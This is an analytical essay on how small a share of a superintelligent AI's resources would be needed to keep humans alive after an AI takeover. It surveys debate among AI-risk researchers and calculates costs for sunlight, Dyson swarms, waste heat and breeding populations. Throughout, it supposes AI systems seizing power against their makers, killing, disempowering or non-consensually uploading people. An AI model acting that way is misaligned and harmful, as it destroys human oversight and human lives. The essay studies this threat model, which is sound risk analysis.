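# How small a share of resources would be enough to prevent human extinction

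## The argument that a very small share would be enough

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what would happen to people if AI systems came to control the world. Part of the dispute is about what share of its resources an AI would need to use to keep people alive. An AI civilization could in time draw on the energy of whole stars, and later of other galaxies, and keeping eight billion people alive would seem to take only a tiny share of that. Estimates range from about a billionth of the total down to a trillionth. Some writers argue that if the share is that small, an AI would need to care about people only very slightly in order to spare them.

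Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building powerful AI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes the question *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* and the answer "There are many negligible expenses, and it would need a reason to pay ours." Similarly, almost nobody stores forty-one stones at home, though it would cost next to nothing, and most people don't give the nearest anthill the sugar that would keep it well fed.

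### Two payers and some definitions

The debate just described is about an AI civilization that has taken power and decides whether to spend some of its resources on human survival. Present-day society faces a similar decision. It can spend money on protection against asteroids, pandemics or AI, and its budget is world output, the value of all the goods and services that the world produces in a year.

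A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who made them. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) does not count cases in which the AIs get their power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal.

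Extinction means that no living humans remain. Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it results in every human being dead within 300 years. He does not count people as dead if they consent to becoming uploads, which are digital emulations of their own brains. Others would count them as dead, so anyone who makes an estimate has to say which rule they are using.

Even if a very small share of resources would be enough to prevent extinction, humans could still be disempowered, meaning that they live on but no longer control their future or most resources. An AI could use a billionth of the available resources to keep everyone alive and take the rest. Greenblatt expects that the long-run future would then probably be much less good.

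"Everything else" here means reachable resources, which are the matter and energy a civilization could ever get to, given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Expansion keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of range, so the total shrinks while a civilization waits, even if it uses up no material.

### How the debate developed

Soares set out the case for extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He asked only why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them. He wrote that the biosphere holds energy, and that the AI can take this as well as the Sun's. If it encloses the Sun or pulls it apart, the Earth freezes, even if the AI has no use for human bodies. People who have built one superintelligence might also build a second, and Soares thought it would be easier for the first to remove them than to guard against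 a rival. Trade would not help for long, because a capable enough AI could turn people's atoms into a better trading partner.

Soares also considered horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars arrived. The remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. He accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would likewise keep them, but objects that nobody knows how to build one. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

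Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post and asked for quantities. He guessed that killing people could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, mostly by avoiding a delay of perhaps a month. He argued that almost any preference the AI had about people, whether it wanted them to live or wanted them dead, would outweigh a gain that small. If so, the outcome depends almost entirely on the question Soares had set aside, whether the AI would care at all.

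Christiano thought it was unjustified to be confident that an AI would be indifferent to humans. He argued that preferences seem to form messily, and that humans would be the civilization that created the AI and dealt with it from the start. He also pointed out that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things like treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent, and attributed more of that risk to conflict and the AI's other preferences than to incidental killing for resources.

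Soares responded by adding a note to his post about the scope of its argument. He agreed that the argument from indifference cannot show by itself that everyone will probably die, and that it also needs an argument that the AI is unlikely to care. He called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But he expected such an AI to create an optimized facsimile of humanity, which he counts as killing people. The two men therefore disagreed less than the exchange suggests about how small a share of resources human survival would take, and more about what an AI that cared a little would care about.

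Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, agreed with Christiano almost entirely. But he objected to treating the matter as a side issue, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. He argued that a forecast of near-certain death therefore has to be accurate.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against a cruder claim. Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, had said that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which Yudkowsky compared to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault will not send you $77, though he could easily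 spend that much on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to". Yudkowsky's point is that whether Arnault spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Even if Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of randomly chosen purposes, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible purposes than that.

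Commenters criticized the essay's example. One noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, on the order of a thousandth of his wealth, so a prediction that he would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another observed that he has to refuse most such requests because so many people could make them (giving $77 to every person alive would cost more than $600 billion), whereas there is only one Earth to spare sunlight for. Several complained that Yudkowsky had not answered Christiano's argument.

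The objections show that Arnault was a poor example. I don't think they weaken the narrow claim he was meant to illustrate, because he had some reason to choose the causes he gave to, and a person's general generosity is weak evidence that they will give anything to a particular cause.

By 2025 the disagreement had hardly narrowed. In their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares calculated that 8 billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, and argued that a superintelligence would spare that power only if it cared about the result more than about anything else 800 gigawatts could achieve. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of long-run resources, and concluded that an extremely small motive could be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing them. He guessed that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about 25 percent of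 the time and would kill about half of all people in expectation. He called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

### Comparing willingness with cost

The remark about 800 gigawatts suggests the right comparison, which is between preventing human extinction and the best alternative use of the same resources. Even a very rich actor can prefer the alternative.

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and let *V* be the value it places on what it could do with all of them. Sparing people takes a share *s*, so it costs the AI *sV*. If human survival is worth *H* to it, the AI does better by paying when *H* > *sV*, or in other words when *H*/*V* > *s*. The ratio *H*/*V* is the largest share it would give up. An AI for which that ratio is a millionth would pay a price of a billionth with a great deal to spare. An AI for which it is exactly zero would not pay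 a trillionth, or any smaller price. (If extra resources matter less and less to the AI as it acquires more, the last billionth is worth less to it than a billionth of the whole, and the same concern for people buys a larger share.)

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 units from each star it uses, and gains only 10 from each star it hands over to humans. Killing 8 billion people would lose this AI as much value as giving up eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion somewhat to avoid killing them. But it would not give them a star, because using the star itself is worth a hundred times more to it, so people would survive but be disempowered. The commenter put the chance that training would leave an AI with preferences of this kind at only about 1 percent.

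People therefore survive by this route only if whoever would provide the resources is willing to give a larger share than survival requires, and acts on that willingness. An AI might also kill large numbers of people to win power, or might want something done to them that amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive to keep people alive would do little to reduce either kind of death.

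The argument includes a condition about acting because a slight desire often doesn't lead to action. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, since even these take attention and planning. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, know this about itself, and never act on it.

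These estimates involve three different fractions, and a household example can show how they differ. Suppose a family earns $60,000 a year and its cellar floods.

- The **sufficient share** is the smallest fraction of the payer's resources that would achieve the purpose if the payer spent it that way. If a pump costing $300 a year would keep the cellar dry, the sufficient share is 0.5 percent.
- The **willingness share** is the largest fraction the payer would give up for the purpose. If the family would pay as much as $1,800 a year before abandoning the cellar, it is 3 percent.
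- The **optimal share** is the fraction at which one more unit of spending is worth exactly what it costs. The family cannot be sure that the pump is enough, so a backup battery at $60 a year may be worth having and a second pump not. That puts the optimal share at about 0.6 percent.

In this example, the optimal share is slightly above the sufficient one, but it can also be well below it. If the same family lived beside a river, a wall that kept out every flood might cost $6,000 a year, a tenth of its income. The family could sensibly build a lower wall for $1,200 because the extra height would cost more than the damage from the rare floods it prevented. A family willing to pay $300 for a plumber will still have a wet cellar if it never calls one.

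For an AI civilization, what matters is whether the share of resources it is willing to spend on preventing human extinction is at least the share that would be enough. Present-day society can usually reduce the risks it faces but not remove them, so the optimal share matters more in its case.

### What the fractions come to in money

Christiano translated a trillionth of humanity's resources into $100 a year. That was close to the actual figure for 2023, when world output at market exchange rates was about $107 trillion according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The amounts below use the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for 2026, and the last column divides them among 8 billion people.

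| Share of world output | Amount per year, 2026 | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | $126 | under two millionths of a cent |
| One billionth | about $126,000 | under two thousandths of a cent |
| One millionth | about $126 million | 1.6 cents |
| One thousandth | about $126 billion | about $16 |

The table includes one thousandth because Greenblatt treats anything above it as a large amount of motivation. Converting currencies by domestic purchasing power instead of market rates raises the IMF total to about $223 trillion. This less than doubles each amount in the table, a small difference when neighbouring rows differ by a factor of a thousand.

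The dollar amounts are actual budgets for present-day society, but only an aid to intuition for an AI civilization. World output is produced anew each year, while the resources an AI civilization can reach are a stock that it can use once, so only the fraction carries over to its case. For present-day society, a billionth of world output would pay one good salary, and nobody thinks that a single employee could protect the world from pandemics.

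## Deciding what has to survive

The share of resources needed depends on what counts as human survival, so an estimate has to define that first. Survival could mean that eight billion people go on living where they live now, or only that a computer somewhere holds enough information to make people again. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks keeping Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, and possibly less.

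The table lists five versions of survival, ordered roughly from most to least resources needed. The resource figures are Greenblatt's, and he gives none for a small population or for stored data.

| What survives | Which living people die | Does it avert extinction? | Share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on an intact Earth | None | Yes | Under a billionth |
| Everyone, in shelters on a ruined Earth | None, if the shelters have room for all | Yes | Less than an intact Earth |
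| A small breeding population | Nearly everyone | Yes, if it lasts | No figure |
| Uploads | None or all, depending on whether an upload is the same person | Only if uploads count as living humans | About a trillionth, perhaps less |
| Stored brain scans or genetic data | Everyone | No, unless someone later remakes humans | No figure |

### From shelters to stored data

Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and house people in shelters. Nobody would have to die, but everyone would depend on machinery. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that a closed settlement of 1,000 people would use about 307 tonnes of oxygen and 226 tonnes of dry food a year. If the settlement had a sealed volume of 100,000 cubic metres and its air processing stopped, carbon dioxide would rise to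 ten times its normal level in about 16 hours. If the AI lost interest in them, people in shelters could not survive for long, even though they could have done so on an intact Earth.

An AI could prevent extinction with fewer resources by sheltering a few hundred or a few thousand people and letting everyone else die. It is uncertain where this option belongs in the table, because keeping a thousand human bodies alive might well take fewer resources than running eight billion uploads.

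Whether uploaded people count as having survived depends on consent as well as technology. Greenblatt does not consider people dead if they consented to being uploaded, but does if the AI uploaded them without consent, unless they would accept it on reflection. By this standard, the same minds running on the same computer could count as either human survival or extinction. Other people reject uploading even with consent, because they regard a copy with their memories as something like a twin.

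Besides the 300-year limit, Greenblatt's definition of extinction requires that the takeover cause the deaths. He does not count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. He also excludes humans the AI might later create who have no real connection to people alive today.

That last exclusion matters for stored data, the option that uses the fewest resources. An AI could scan everyone's brain and keep the files without running them. To use even less, it could skip the scans and keep only genetic data and the internet's archives. It could then remake humanity when this became convenient, with AIs standing in for the first human society until the children grew up. In the first case, everyone alive today would at best remain in storage until someone ran their files, and in the second they would all die.

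Storage also provides only part of what human survival requires. Turyshev notes that frozen sperm and embryos can add ancestors to a settlement's gene pool but cannot replace pregnancy, care or the equipment that preserves them. An AI that kept the files would have to make a second decision, perhaps millions of years later, to spend the resources a living population needs.

### How many people a breeding population needs

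A minimum viable population is the smallest one that has a good chance of lasting. Many of the estimates for humans come from studies of voyages to other stars, on which a group would have to reproduce for centuries without newcomers. A group living in an AI's shelter would be in much the same position. The estimates range from about a hundred people to more than forty thousand.

The high figures come from Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University. His paper *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) considers a voyage of five generations, or about 150 years. He based his estimate on population genetics and the sizes below which wild animal populations rarely fall, and assumed at least one severe catastrophe on the way. He concluded that 14,000 to 44,000 founders would arrive in good health and recommended 40,000,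 of whom 23,400 would be of breeding age.

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) found that a voyage of 6,300 years needs at least 98 founders. The program simulates each crew member's life year by year, with random deaths, infertility and pairings, and repeats the voyage a hundred times. A disaster kills 30 percent of the crew in year 2500. The ship holds 500 people, and couples may have children only while it is less than 90 percent full. The simulation forbids any inbreeding. About half the voyages succeeded with 50 founders, at least 94 percent with 68, and all of them with 98.

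Marin and Beluffi's voyage is forty times longer than Smith's but needs far fewer people, partly because their simulated crew chooses its partners and births with great care. A more important reason is that the program leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the chance loss of gene variants in small groups), which were Smith's main concern. Marin and Beluffi therefore call 98 a lower limit.

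Smith also had a different goal. According to the review *World ships* (2020), he wanted about 10,000 people to arrive, roughly the size of a natural human breeding population, so that they could found a healthy new one. In his simulations, groups of about 2,000 could last for some centuries if only births and deaths mattered, but he did not recommend that number. In Space.com's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he asked whether travellers wanted to "just squeak by" or to go in good health. According to the review, his lower and middle figures are reasonable, but his highest ones are too high.

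A standard formula shows how much depends on the chosen level of health. Let *N* be the number of effective breeders, an idealized count that is usually well below the headcount. In each generation, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*) of the remaining genetic diversity, so after *G* generations the accumulated inbreeding is

*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*G*.

Turyshev calculates how many effective breeders a population needs to limit inbreeding over 40 generations, roughly a thousand years. It needs about 390 to keep the inbreeding coefficient within 5 percent, and about 1,990 to keep it within 1 percent. For comparison, the child of two first cousins has a coefficient of 6.25 percent. Turyshev does not treat either limit as a safety threshold for humans and concludes that no universal founding number exists.

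Wildlife biologists find a similar spread. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports simulations of 1,198 species in which 500 individuals could guard against inbreeding, while long-term evolutionary success required about 5,000. Far fewer are needed over a short period. In a simulation described in the review *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*, 22 settlers could keep a Mars colony at ten people or more for 28 years.

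Labor may set a higher minimum population than genetics does. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked how many people it would take to do all the work that survival on Mars requires. He assumed that settlers can work about 31 percent of their total time, after allowing for sleep, meals, children and the elderly. Larger groups need less work per person because they share habitats and machines, and 110 people is the smallest group with enough working hours. Machines that did all the work would remove this limit, so Salotti's number applies more to human refuges than to people in an AI's care.

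Rules about births can matter more than the number of founders. When Marin and Beluffi held every crew to an average of two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300 years. Two children per woman are too few when some people are infertile or die young. PLOS's *To avoid extinction, we may need to have more babies* (2025), a press release about work by Takuya Okabe and colleagues, puts the rate that reliably avoids extinction at 2.7, because chance alone can wipe out a small population. Both crews would have outlasted Greenblatt's 300 years, so by his rule an AI that kept people to the same birth limit would not have caused extinction.

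Far more people would have to survive if nobody were looking after them. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, gives a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000. But she guesses that the point below which extinction becomes more likely than not is somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors, because scattered groups would also have to feed themselves and withstand droughts and disease. Falling below the minimum would not make extinction certain. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

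Her optimism about larger numbers depends on the groups dying out independently of one another. If 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation fits a pandemic or a famine better than an AI takeover, in which a single decision, or the waste heat from an industrial expansion, could kill every group at once.

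The dispute over how many people must survive makes little difference to an AI's budget, because even 40,000 people are only 1/200,000 of the present population. The dispute matters more to present-day society, which would have to pay for every place in any refuge it built.

### Survival without control of the future

An AI that kept humanity alive on a billionth of the reachable resources might treat people very well. Farm animals suffer because people can produce meat and eggs more cheaply that way. But a mature superintelligence would have no work for humans to do, so it would gain nothing from conditions that hurt them. Once it had decided to keep them alive, giving them excellent medicine and government would take few additional resources.

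The size of the allotment would still limit what people could become. Only so much matter fits around one star, which limits how much computing they could do there and so how close any of them could come to the abilities of the AIs in charge. After the stars burn out, a smaller store of energy would support fewer people or a shorter future. Better technology could not help people catch up, because the AIs would have the same technology and nearly all the matter. People would be permanently disempowered, however pleasant their lives. Even this outcome requires an AI that cares about them a little and whose successors continue to care.

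Soares thinks such a reserve would lose most of what matters. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* he conceded that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star. He had not thought much about which was most likely, because he mainly cared about filling the reachable universe with something wonderful. One commenter objected that he had moved from arguing that the AI would kill everyone to arguing that the outcome would be bad even if it did not. Shulman added that a small share need not confine people to the solar system or to primitive technology, since an AI could avoid both using few resources.

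Much of this disagreement is about values. If the future's value is proportional to the resources people control, nearly all of it is lost when humanity keeps only a billionth of them. But a billionth is enough to achieve most of what matters if the main goal is that nobody now alive gets killed. The small shares in the table are relevant only to that goal, since the first view calls for a large fraction of the universe.

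### Pricing one version and expecting another

An AI that would give up enough resources to upload people might not give up enough to spare living people, though it is a common mistake to assume it would. Suppose an AI would give up one part in a hundred billion of its resources for humanity. That is ten times what uploads need if Greenblatt's estimate of a trillionth is right. But if keeping Earth intact takes half a billionth, that is fifty times what the AI would give up. People who expected to go on living at home because survival takes so few resources would instead be uploaded, perhaps without being asked.

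A more generous AI might make the same choice. If uploads satisfied whatever concern it had for humanity, it would have no reason to use more resources to preserve bodies and oceans, even if it could easily do so.

The figures are easy to confuse because a trillionth can refer to different outcomes. A trillionth of resources, the low end of the range Christiano gives in his reply to Soares's post, would keep people living on a habitable planet, while Greenblatt's trillionth would preserve them only as uploads.

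## Costing energy, sunlight and material

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts. Yudkowsky and Soares round this to 100 in *If Anyone Builds It*, which gives 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. Society uses about 18,000 gigawatts for all purposes, according to *Welfare biology and AI*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so human bodies run on the equivalent of about 4 percent of that. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and 800 gigawatts is about 2 parts in 10^15 of its output.

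### From bodies to a living planet

The 800 gigawatts covers only the energy in the food people eat, and growing that food takes far more. In *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, Casey Handmer estimates that the best plants, at the peak of their growth, capture about 1 percent of the energy in the light that falls on them. At that rate, one person's 100 watts of food takes 10,000 watts of sunlight, and feeding everyone takes 80,000 gigawatts.

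Real farming needs more light than this, because people don't eat stalks and livestock eat much of the crop. By Clamons's figures, the world's crops, pasture and managed woodland store about 2,200 gigawatts in new growth, nearly three times what human bodies use. If these plants store 1 percent of the light they receive, they need 220,000 gigawatts of sunlight, about 0.6 trillionths of the Sun's output. An AI that could make food from electricity would need much less light, since Handmer notes that solar panels produce useful energy about a hundred times as efficiently as plants do.

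Shelter, heating, transport and manufacturing add less than food does. If everyone kept using energy at today's average rate of about 2,250 watts per person, humanity would use 5 parts in 10^14 of the Sun's output.

A livable climate takes far more energy than any other item. The Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight, some 200,000 times what human bodies use, or more than 20 megawatts for each person. Clamons estimates that all solar panels, crops, wild plants and plankton together use only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs. Nearly all the rest warms the land, sea and air. People living outdoors need that warmth, though people in sealed shelters could do without it.

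### Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI would threaten that supply if it built a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. According to the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, his proposal required only enough separate collectors to absorb the light, not the solid shell that many people picture.

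By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/*d*)² / 4.

With *R* = 6,371 kilometres and *d* = 149.6 million kilometres, this comes to 4.5 parts in 10^10, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The figure is correct, though he got it from an OpenAI chatbot and checked only its order of magnitude.

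The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The FAQ says that a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun has about 600 million times the Earth's surface area, but taking one part in 600 million as the Earth's share would overstate it about fourfold. A globe blocks only as much light as a flat disc of the same radius, which has a quarter of the globe's surface area. Clamons understates the share when he writes that 10 billion Earths' worth of sunlight misses the planet, since the correct number is about 2.2 billion.

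### Whether a gap that small would be enough

A 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, described in the Forum post, puts the collectors in orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun. To let sunlight reach the Earth, a gap in the collectors would have to follow the Earth around the Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that collectors closer to the Sun must orbit faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance they would go round in 88 days, so new collectors would keep moving into the line between the Sun and the Earth.

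*Welfare biology and AI* describes two ways to keep the collectors from blocking Earth's sunlight. One is to leave empty the whole ring that the Sun–Earth line sweeps out in a year. The ring is as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and covers about 4 parts in 10^5 of the sphere. (The post also gives this as a hundred-thousandth, which is too low.) The other is to give the collectors sensors and thrusters, so that each one moves aside for the short time it would be in the way. This leaves only about 5 parts in 10^10 of the sphere empty at any moment.

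The larger figure applies if the positions in the ring stay permanently empty, but ordinary orbits make that impossible. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a tilted orbit at Mercury's distance crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, and therefore the ring, twice in each revolution. As Lacki (2025) notes in *Ground to Dust*, a swarm needs tilted orbits to collect the light that the Sun sends out at all latitudes.

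To stay out of the ring, collectors would have to hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting. They would have to weigh about a gram per square metre, compared with almost 4 kilograms for Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors. Orbiting collectors would have to move aside or turn edge-on as they crossed the ring. If they can do that, they need to do it only when the Earth is behind them, and the smaller figure applies.

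Both figures leave out the Sun's width, which is about 109 times the Earth's. Light reaches the Earth from every part of the Sun's disc, in a cone that narrows towards the Earth and is still about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. The gap would have to be that wide to give the Earth full sunlight. The table shows how much of the sphere each design would leave open.

| Design at Mercury's distance | Treating the Sun as a point | Treating the Sun as a disc |
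|---|---|---|
| Collectors turn aside only when the Earth is behind them | 4.5 parts in 10^10 | 1.4 parts in 10^5 |
| The ring stays empty all year | 4.3 parts in 10^5 | 0.7 percent |

About 30,000 times as much light would escape through the wider moving gap as would reach the Earth. Additional collectors farther out could catch the light that missed the Earth and reduce the loss to nearly 4.5 parts in 10^10 of the Sun's output, but they would take more material. An AI could also close the gap completely and light the Earth with lamps. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm turns about a third of the light it captures into useful power, so replacing all the Earth's sunlight this way would take at least 14 parts in 10^10. The 4.5 figure is therefore close to the minimum needed to keep the Earth intact and sunlit, and a careless design could use thousands of times more.

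### Waste heat and upkeep

Even a perfect gap would not keep the Earth habitable, because the collectors give off heat. A swarm has to radiate away all the energy it uses unless it sends some out of the system, for example as radio waves, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). If a swarm at Mercury's distance radiated equally in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared power from it as it now receives from the Sun. Direct sunlight through the gap would bring the total to roughly twice what the Earth receives now.

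A planet's radiating temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs. Doubling the power multiplies the temperature by about 1.19, which would take the Earth from about 255 kelvin to about 303, a warming of nearly 50 degrees Celsius. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that the panels would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed their infrared carefully. Aiming it would add a design requirement but need not use much energy, since the Earth fills only about a billionth of the sky as seen from the nearest collectors.

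Preventing human extinction could take a much larger share of resources if an AI didn't control its waste heat so precisely. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that a sphere of solar cells could stay cool enough to work and keep the Earth habitable only if it extended beyond the Earth's orbit. The sphere would then need no gap to let sunlight reach the Earth, but much of the heat would also be inside it. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that large complete spheres would warm the Earth by 140 degrees.

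Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would yield 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would cover 22 percent of the full sphere, according to pv magazine, so complete coverage at the same efficiency would yield about 18 percent of the Sun's power. An AI that stopped at the partial sphere to protect the Earth would give up more than three quarters of the power available from the full sphere. However, Peters was not trying to calculate how much power an AI would give up to keep humans alive, and the amount of silicon in the solar system also influenced his design. An AI that could direct its waste heat away from the Earth would lose far less power.

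Heat also limits what an AI could do on the Earth. *Welfare biology and AI* calculates that waste heat equal to 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. That much power is nearly a hundred times what society uses now, but only about 4 trillionths of the Sun's output, so in the long run an AI would lose very little power by keeping its industry off the Earth.

A gap would need constant maintenance. As collectors failed and drifted, a swarm that once spared the Earth would gradually begin to block its light. The Forum post counts the thrusters needed for dodging as a real extra expense, but a working swarm would probably need most of this equipment anyway. Lacki calculates that a dense swarm on random orbits would destroy itself within about a year. The average time before a collector gets hit is roughly

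*t* = *P* / (2π*F*),

where *P* is the time an orbit takes and *F* is the fraction of the sphere that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, *t* is about two months. The first collisions would scatter fragments that caused others, so by Lacki's estimate the whole swarm could be in pieces in little more than two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) finds that the estimate holds up even when the orbits are only partly random. An AI that already tracked and steered all its collectors could keep them out of the Earth's light for little extra.

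### Earth's material

The Earth has a much larger share of the solar system's matter than of the Sun's light. The Sun has 333,000 times the Earth's mass, according to SPS Observer's *Watt How Much Energy Is There* (2025), and it contains nearly all the mass of the solar system. The Earth therefore makes up about 3 parts in a million of the total. The eight planets together have the mass of about 447 Earths, so the Earth makes up about 0.2 percent of their mass. It makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets.

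The choice among these shares depends on how the AI would use the matter. One commenter on *The Sun is big* compared the Earth's share of planetary mass to the share of land that people set aside as national parks. Another replied that the comparison fails if we measure land by its economic productivity. The same objection applies to planets, because a tonne of rock near the Sun may be worth more to an AI than a tonne of hydrogen deep inside Jupiter.

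A swarm would not need the Earth's material. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses half of Mercury, or less than 3 percent of the Earth's mass, and according to the Forum post, much thinner mirrors would take less than a hundredth of that. Dyson considered a far heavier structure, a shell two to three metres thick made from Jupiter's mass, at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Adding the Earth would have made it only about 0.3 percent heavier.

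The Earth is also worth little as fuel. The post estimates that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day, and that the uranium and thorium in the continental crust would supply about another half day. Together that is about 5 parts in 10^13 of what the Sun will give off over the five billion or so years it has left. An AI that wanted energy would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth's matter alone, apart from any delay while it got started elsewhere. An AI that wanted matter to build computers or probes would give up a share of its resources thousands of times larger than the Earth's share of sunlight.

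Most of the planet's mass is useful to people only because its gravity holds the air and oceans in place. The Earth's mass is about 750 billion tonnes per person. If a sealed shelter took 1,000 tonnes of material per person, housing everyone would use about a billionth of that mass and leave the rest for the AI.

### The cost of subsistence

Keeping everyone alive takes a much larger share of what society has today. If bare subsistence costs $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, then subsistence for 8 billion people costs about $8.8 trillion a year. That is about 4 percent of world output, which the IMF puts at $223 trillion when adjusted, like the World Bank's line, for differences in purchasing power. The line is in 2021 prices, and allowing for inflation since then brings the share closer to 5 percent.

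If output grew a hundredfold while the prices of food and shelter stayed the same, subsistence would cost about 0.04 percent of output. Output would have to grow about forty-million-fold for that share to fall to a billionth.

But prices might change. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* imagines farmers who can't pay their rent because mechanized cotton plantations outbid them for the land. Another describes food and oxygen becoming complex, expensive products in an economy that is rapidly taking the Earth apart. Machines could outbid people for sunlit land in the same way. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would turn the 10,000 watts of sunlight that grow one person's food into 2,000 watts of electricity. A landowner would then want at least as much for the field as machines would pay for that electricity.

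Suppose rent on farmland equals 10 percent of world output and farming for people uses 45 percent of that land, which is Clamons's figure for agriculture's share of arable land today. The land that feeds people then costs 4.5 percent of output. That share stays the same if output and rents both grow a hundredfold, and it rises if rents grow faster than output. Clamons reports an estimate that a plant-based diet would cut the need for arable land by 75 percent, which would lower the share to about 1.1 percent. Economic growth alone would not lower it further.

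The price of farmland would fall if machines got most of their land and energy in space, because they would compete less for fields on Earth. Until then, landowners could live well on rising rents, but people who depended on wages or a fixed allowance might be unable to afford food, even though the world would be far richer than it is today.

### Choosing the denominator

The table compares the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use with the power available to five possible providers. The last provider controls ten billion stars like the Sun, far fewer than our galaxy contains.

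| What the payer controls | Power in watts | Share that 800 gigawatts takes |
|---|---|---|
| All the energy society uses today | 1.8 × 10^13 | 4 percent |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 5 parts in a million |
| Peters's partial Dyson sphere | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 parts in 10^14 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 parts in 10^15 |
| Ten billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10^36 | 2 parts in 10^25 |

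The share is small mostly because whoever provides the energy is assumed to control so much of it. Taking the share from the Sun's total output, instead of from the energy humanity uses today, makes it about 20 trillion times smaller. The share becomes about 200,000 times larger if the energy needed includes all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, instead of only what human bodies use.

An AI with more than a billion stars like the Sun could leave people the whole solar system and give up less than a billionth of its energy, so Greenblatt's estimate for an intact Earth does not depend on careful design of the gap. But an AI that had only just taken over would have little more than the energy in the first row. If it counted only what it controlled at that moment, keeping people alive would take a few percent of its resources.

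## Costing the delay to an industrial expansion

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt both think that an AI civilization that spared people might lose more from delay than from anything else. Growing as fast as possible would ruin the Earth, so to keep people alive it would have to grow more slowly or move its industry into space first. Either choice would delay its spread to other galaxies, and during the delay the expansion of the universe would carry some of them permanently out of reach.

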